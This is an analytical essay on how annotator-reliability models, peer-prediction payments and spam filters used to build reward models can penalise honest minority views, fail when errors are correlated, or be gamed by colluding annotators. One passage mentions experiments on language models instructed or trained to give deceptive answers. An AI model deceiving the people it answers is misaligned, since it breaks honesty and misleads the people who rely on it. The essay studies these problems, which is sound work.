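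Qiu and colleagues partly address this worry by testing participants from three model families, Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Small experts still distinguished honest from deceptive answers. But the deceptive models were told to deceive, or in one case deceived after training on human feedback, and the tests don't isolate mistakes that honest models share. Different families may also have learned the same misconceptions from similar text.

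The results by subject are somewhat concerning. Across subjects and models, the average peer score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could explain this pattern, but Qiu and colleagues instead suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects.

The problem is more direct for Mytsyk and colleagues, whose 64 respondents are all the same model. On the question about Mongolia, three responses from one group all reasoned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, then agreed with the user's claim that it isn't. Their agreement came from the shared prompt and training rather than from independent judgments. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve any errors in the model's beliefs.

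Rewarding surprisingly common answers doesn't fully solve this. In the Philadelphia example, the minority had information that others lacked. Two samples from one model come from the same weights and prompt, so they differ only by chance. A minority answer may come from better reasoning, but it may also be a random error.

Another of Bergemann and colleagues' mechanisms makes use of differences between models. Two agents know the right action but have opposite biases, and the developer knows how one agent's bias relates to the other's. A reward based on the gap between their actions can then reveal both biases and nearly remove them. Two copies with the same bias would act alike however large the bias was, so the gap would not reveal it.

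## When the majority's view is treated as the truth

Reliability models and peer payments both evaluate annotators by comparing their answers with everyone else's. When honest people disagree, either method can misclassify the smaller group as careless or hostile.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose ten honest annotators label many pairs of responses. On factual pairs, one response is correct and all ten choose it. On contested pairs, seven prefer one response and the same three people always prefer the other. The collector doesn't know which pairs are contested.

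### Seven and three under a reliability model

Suppose each annotator also clicks the wrong button on one pair in ten. If every pair is contested, EM starts from a majority vote that usually follows the seven, and ends with an estimated accuracy of about 0.9 for each of the seven and 0.1 for each of the three. An accuracy of 0.1 gives a vote a weight of ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20, so when one of the three votes for b, the model counts the vote as evidence for a. It therefore treats a 7 to 3 split as if all ten had agreed, and puts the odds for the majority's answer at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

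The estimate for the three depends on how many of the pairs are contested.

| Share of pairs that are contested | Estimated accuracy of the three | Weight of each of their votes | Odds for the majority's answer when the crowd splits 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | About 207,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | About 4.8 million to 1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | −2.20 | About 3.5 billion to 1 |

When half of the pairs are contested, the model cannot distinguish the three annotators from people who click at random, so it also gives their labels no weight on the factual pairs, where they are as accurate as anyone else. The two-coin model doesn't help, because the three disagree with the majority equally often whichever response is better.

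Training a reward model on the ten raw votes for a contested pair gives a score gap of 0.85. Training it on the inferred label pushes the gap towards ln(9¹⁰) ≈ 22, or as far as the training procedure allows. If every pair were contested, a 6 to 4 split would also give 22, because the model that infers the label would reverse the four minority votes.

EM's calculations are correct, but the model is wrongly applied to questions of taste. If each pair had a right answer and the seven could see it, the choices of three people who nearly always picked the other response would be good evidence that the response they rejected was right. The terminology can make the error harder to notice. Shejole and colleagues call an annotator with β = −1 "adversarial", and on contested pairs the three would receive an estimate close to −1.

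The median rule for feature weights has the same bias without estimating anyone's reliability, since it follows the seven on every contested feature.

### What honest dissent costs under peer payments

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) criticises majority voting for discouraging honest feedback and missing good information from the minority, and presents peer prediction as a remedy. Peer prediction removes the incentive to repeat the most common answer on every task, but it still pays people less for being in the minority.

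Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays for agreement with a random peer on the same task minus agreement on different tasks. Suppose half of the pairs are contested and half are factual, the first and second responses each win half the time, and nobody misclicks. Two people from the same group always agree on the same pair and agree half the time on different pairs, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two people from opposite groups agree only on the factual pairs, so each earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Each of the seven people in the majority has six allies among nine possible peers and earns 6/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33 on average. Each of the three in the minority has two allies and earns 2/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11.

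A minority annotator who instead votes with the majority matches seven peers and earns 7/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.39. The next table shows how these payments change with the share of contested pairs.

| Share of pairs that are contested | One of the seven, honest | One of the three, honest | One of the three, imitating the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.17 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

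Above about 64%, an honest member of the minority earns less than someone who clicks at random, who gets zero.

To imitate the majority, an annotator must know how it will vote. If the three annotators cannot tell contested pairs from factual ones, honesty still earns them the most when half the pairs are contested, since reversing every answer would earn −0.11. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that annotators cannot tell the difference, but in practice people often know when their opinion is unusual, especially on politics or religion.

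If all three imitate the seven, everyone earns 0.5, so the majority gains as well. The collector then sees ten people who agree on every pair and cannot tell from the labels that three are pretending. The disagreement could also disappear without any lying if the three leave for better-paid work.

### When surprise favours the minority

Bayesian truth serum doesn't reward agreement as such, so a minority answer can earn more than a majority one, depending on people's forecasts. The table gives information scores for a 7 to 3 split under three sets of forecasts.

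| Forecasts of the minority's share | Geometric mean of forecasts | Score for the minority's answer | Score for the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven say 10%, the three say 40% | 15% | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| Everyone says 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| The seven say 30%, the three say 50% | 35% | −0.15 | 0.10 |

BTS protects dissent best in the top row, where the majority hardly knows that the other view exists and the minority's answer is therefore surprisingly common. In the middle row, everyone knows the minority's size, so neither answer earns anything.

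The bottom row describes a minority that overestimates its own support, a well-known tendency that *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) calls the false consensus effect. Here the seven know the true figure and the three guess too high, so the group's forecast is above 30% and the minority's answer scores lower than the majority's. Three people who saw such scores on many pairs would learn that their honest answers paid less.

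The surprisingly popular rule would choose the minority's answer in the top row, where the average forecast is 19%, and the majority's answer in the bottom row, where the average forecast is 36%. The majority of seven and the minority of three each hold the same opinion in both rows, so on a question of taste the rule's choice depends only on how well the two groups know each other.

### Whom reliability filters remove

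These examples assume that the minority consists of honest people with stable views. Few datasets let researchers check whether filters remove such people in practice, because collectors usually delete the spammers' answers before publishing.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two that kept annotators identified as spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 items, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered a survey about their experiences, and 40 of them were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators by three common measures and removed those at the bottom. MACE, which is related to the Dawid-Skene model, estimates how often each person is spamming. CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa are based on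 agreement between annotators.

On the worker survey, no measure at any cutoff classified people as spammers or genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody did. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy and removing a genuine annotator lowers it, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed less than a tenth of the annotators, and they did best at cutoffs of around 2% to 4%. Removing more people moved the average label on each item away from the average among genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%.

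The filters fail partly because they detect the wrong behavior. All three measures caught simulated spammers who answered at random, but most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often. If 80% of the majority's answers are "No", a person who always clicks "No" matches the majority 80% of the time. An honest dissenter who disagrees with the majority on half of the items matches it only 50% of the time, and so looks like the worse annotator.

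The list of real spammers isn't certain either. It came from manual checks, attention checks and other records, and may include some genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues also don't break down the removed annotators by demographic group.

There is less evidence about groups. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) cites earlier research by Prabhakaran and colleagues showing that combining labels suppresses the views of minority groups. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, describes data cleaning after annotation as a second point at which people's views are lost. In its example of unequal removal, filters excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women more often than others, but these were automatic filters on images, not on annotators.

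Simulations can show the effect directly because the researcher knows what each group thinks. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other models stayed accurate for the larger group but became less accurate for the smaller one. This follows from the design, since a model that infers one label per item can match only one group when the two disagree.

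The correlation between MACE's estimates of individual annotators' reliability and their true reliability was only 0.58. A collector who relied on such estimates could mistake good annotators who simply disagreed for poor ones.

### Inconsistent annotators and lenient ones

A collector might avoid the problem by removing annotators who contradict themselves instead of those who contradict the majority. This filter would keep the three dissenters, because they always give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues studied such a filter on judgments of harm and found that it changes the verdict as well as the amount of noise.

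Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of that person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected for a random selection of the person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts within the theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme hardly affects the person's ratings.

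The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent annotators would therefore remove many of the more lenient ratings.

The paper's abstract reports that this filter reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. There, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each of 150 prompts and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half, as the filter does, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The abstract's figure seems to add the two comparisons, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

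The measure may also count careful judgment as inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 95 has a large variance within that theme, while someone who rates anything that mentions self-harm 90 has a small one. The second person looks more consistent and also gives higher ratings, which could explain part of the correlation.

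Some of the inconsistency is real, though. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A method that protected every unusual label would protect these ratings too.

Checking the demographic mix before and after filtering would probably not reveal the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, but the personal traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation. The filter would remove lenient people from every group, so the proportions would hardly change.

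Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models. They also point out that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret the same word differently. Two annotators may each be consistent even though one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If the seven and the three differ in this way, the best remedy is to replace the question with two clearer ones.

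### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Agreement can also mislead on factual pairs. If all ten annotators share a misconception, a reliability model will be almost certain of the wrong answer, and if only most of them share it, the few who know better will look unreliable.

Treating the majority's view as the truth can fail badly when mistakes are correlated, as recent experiments with language models show. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions, took 25 samples from each, and combined the answers using majority voting, confidence weighting or the surprisingly popular rule. No method was consistently more accurate than a single sample. On questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance.

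The surprisingly popular rule relies on an informed minority, which the models rarely included, and they were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. On a small set of very hard questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Mytsyk and colleagues cite the study as a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement, but its results give little support for rewarding either when respondents make the same mistakes.

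Models can agree even without shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results on reasoning problems. When one strong model produced twelve candidate solutions, choosing the one that other models agreed with was the most accurate method on every benchmark that wasn't already close to solved. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors among the models. The two results are compatible because agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that people or models would make different mistakes.

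Denisov-Blanch and colleagues assume that human crowds meet this condition because people have different experiences and sources. But annotators who look up the answer in the same chatbot don't meet it, and even those who work alone may have learned the same myth.

Outside evidence can expose some of these errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a medical question-answering system that sampled eight answers to each question. All eight agreed on 746 questions from a medical exam, and they were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). Wang and colleagues then searched for documents that contradicted the agreed answer and had the model answer again. Across their tests, 14% to 26.5% of wrong agreements no longer held, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The difference is useful, but most of the wrong agreements remained. A collector could similarly show annotators a source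 that opposes their shared answer, though a confidently written source could also lead them to abandon a correct one.

### Modelling groups separately from reliability

The most direct remedy for majority bias is to stop assuming one right answer for everyone. NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, gives each item a separate hidden label for each group of annotators. With probability θ_j, annotator j judges item i properly and reports their own group's label. Otherwise, the annotator follows a personal spamming habit, such as always clicking the first response.

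When the seven and the three are in separate groups, every annotator can have a high θ. The model infers one answer for both groups on factual pairs and a different answer for each group on contested ones, so its output also shows which pairs are contested. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, the model's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, and it recovered the smaller group's views with little loss of accuracy for the larger group.

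Recovering a minority group's view takes more labels per item. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time. When it made up 10%, the model would have needed more than fifteen. If five annotators are chosen at random for each item, 17% of items get nobody from a 30% group, and 59% get nobody from a 10% group. Assigning annotators by group would avoid these gaps. With only one label per pair, the two groups never judge the same pair, so comparing them depends on a model of the text.

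NUTMEG also requires data on which group each annotator belongs to. Ivey and colleagues mostly have demographic groups in mind and acknowledge that this means collecting and storing more personal data. On real data, training with NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how different groups would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. One possible reason is that people of the same age, sex or race also disagree about what is offensive. NUTMEG assumes a single right answer within each group, so it treats dissent inside a group as noise and is still biased toward that group's majority.

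A collector can apply the same idea to payments by choosing each annotator's peer from that annotator's own group. If half of the pairs are contested, each of the three then earns 0.5 for honesty, the same as each of the seven. One of the three who imitates the majority agrees with the other two only on factual pairs and earns nothing, so honest dissent becomes the better choice, at least as long as the group's members agree with each other.

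Another option builds on Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement rule, which counts two labels as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The collector could estimate which labels do so separately for each combination of groups. If every pair were contested, an answer of "a" from one of the seven would count as agreeing with a "b" from one of the three, and both would earn 0.5. But a saboteur who reversed every answer would also earn 0.5.

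### Separate reward models and ranges of scores

Group-specific labels are most useful if the developer trains a model that can use them. Suppose again that each annotator clicks the wrong button one time in ten. On a contested pair, a reward model trained only on labels from the seven who prefer a would learn a gap of about 2.2 in favour of a, and one trained only on labels from the three who prefer b would learn the same gap in favour of b. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn a gap of about 0.66 in favour of a, which matches neither group's preference.

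Park and colleagues propose two ways of training separate models. The first gives each annotator a personal set of weights on a few features of the responses. It learns the features from everyone's labels, so each person needs to supply only enough data to learn their own weights. But the annotators' weights have to differ in enough ways. If ten annotators have only two distinct sets of weights, the method can learn at most two features from their labels. The second sorts annotators into clusters and trains one reward model for each cluster, which suits data with few labels per person.

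Fitting separate models makes each one less precise. A model for the three uses only 30% of the labels, so its random error is about 1.8 times that of a model fitted to all of them. Someone also has to decide which model serves a new user whose preferences nobody knows. If the developer wants a single language model, Park and colleagues combine the separate reward models with an explicit rule. The conflict remains, but the developer has to choose how much weight each group gets.

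Giving every cluster equal weight creates a security risk. With ten annotators and two clusters, three people who form their own cluster raise their influence from 30% to 50%. This gives a group of colluders, or one person with three accounts, a reason to pose as a distinct minority. Serving each cluster its own model limits the damage, because the colluders' labels affect only the users assigned to their cluster.

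A distributional reward model is a single model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, developed a method of this kind. If the seven value a response at 2.2 points above the alternative and the three value it at 2.2 below, its average advantage is 0.88, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Another response with an advantage of 0.88 for all ten annotators would have the same average, but the range of scores would show that only the first is contested. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting anyone could then rank responses by how the least satisfied fifth of people would score them.

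Such a ranking lets any group larger than a fifth of the annotators veto a response. This protects the three from responses they strongly dislike, but three colluders could also veto any response they chose.

The range is also hard to estimate from typical preference data, because the same anonymous labels could come from two firm camps or from people with weak preferences. To tell these cases apart, the collector needs to know which labels came from the same person.

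### A sincere minority and a coordinated clique

Suppose the three instead copy a made-up list, as in the earlier example. They agree with one another on every pair and with the seven on about half, just as three honest dissenters would if half of the pairs were contested. A reliability model gives both trios an accuracy of 0.5, and both earn 0.11 under peer payments. Scoring within groups raises the pay of both to 0.5, and a group-aware model that finds its groups from the labels would rate both as highly reliable.

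Research on distributed learning, in which many computers train one model on separate data, has proved similar limits. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose eight of ten computers report 0, one reports −9 and one reports 9, and one of the last two is faulty. If the faulty one reported 9, the honest average is −1, and if it reported −9, the honest average is 1. The reports are the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. Sending more data doesn't help, because a faulty computer can perfectly imitate an honest one with unusual data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) and *VALID* (2024) reach the same conclusion.

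The unavoidable error grows with the distance between honest participants' reports. If the two unusual computers reported −18 and 18, the error would double. Every filter therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how far honest people can disagree. A stricter filter stops more cliques but also removes more honest minorities.

Outside information can distinguish some of these cases. The table compares the three sincere dissenters with annotators who copy an arbitrary list and with a group that wants to steer the model.

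| Outside information | Sincere minority | Copiers of a list | Group with an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions about facts | They pass | They fail about half | They pass, if they lie only on contested pairs |
| New pairs and no chance to confer | They still agree with one another | They stop agreeing | They still agree if they follow a simple rule |
| New annotators, recruited separately | A similar share holds the same view | Nobody gives the same answers | Few hold the view, unless the group can enrol again |
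| Records of accounts and employers | Usually no link | Possibly linked accounts | Possibly a shared interest in the outcome |

Fleisig and colleagues recommend test questions and records such as time spent on each item because labels alone don't identify spammers well. Asking annotators to explain their labels can also help. Ivey and colleagues mention earlier work that used such explanations to separate mistakes from plausible disagreement. But a chatbot can now write a plausible justification for either answer, so explanations are better at exposing careless annotators than those determined to deceive.

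Grouping annotators by information from outside the data also provides some protection. If the collector groups people by verified age or region, three colluders will often fall into different groups, and each will look unreliable within their own. If the collector instead inferred groups from the labels or let people choose their own, the colluders could end up in the same group and avoid looking unreliable.

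A fresh sample of annotators is probably the best single test for a contested topic. If 30% of the population holds the three annotators' view, the chance that none of 20 new annotators shares it is less than 0.1%. If only 10% hold it, the chance is 12%, and the collector would need about 44 new annotators to reduce it to 1%. Doing this for every pair costs too much, but once is enough for each kind of disagreement. The test works only if the new annotators are independent of the old ones, and a company that can place three people in a crowd of ten may be able to place more in the next crowd.

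People who sincerely hold a view can also organise to promote it. Three annotators who dislike cautious answers might discuss this in an online forum and agree to vote against caution. They are then both a minority and a clique, so no test can classify them as only one. The collector can still require them to label independently and limit each person to one account, which keeps their influence in proportion to their number.
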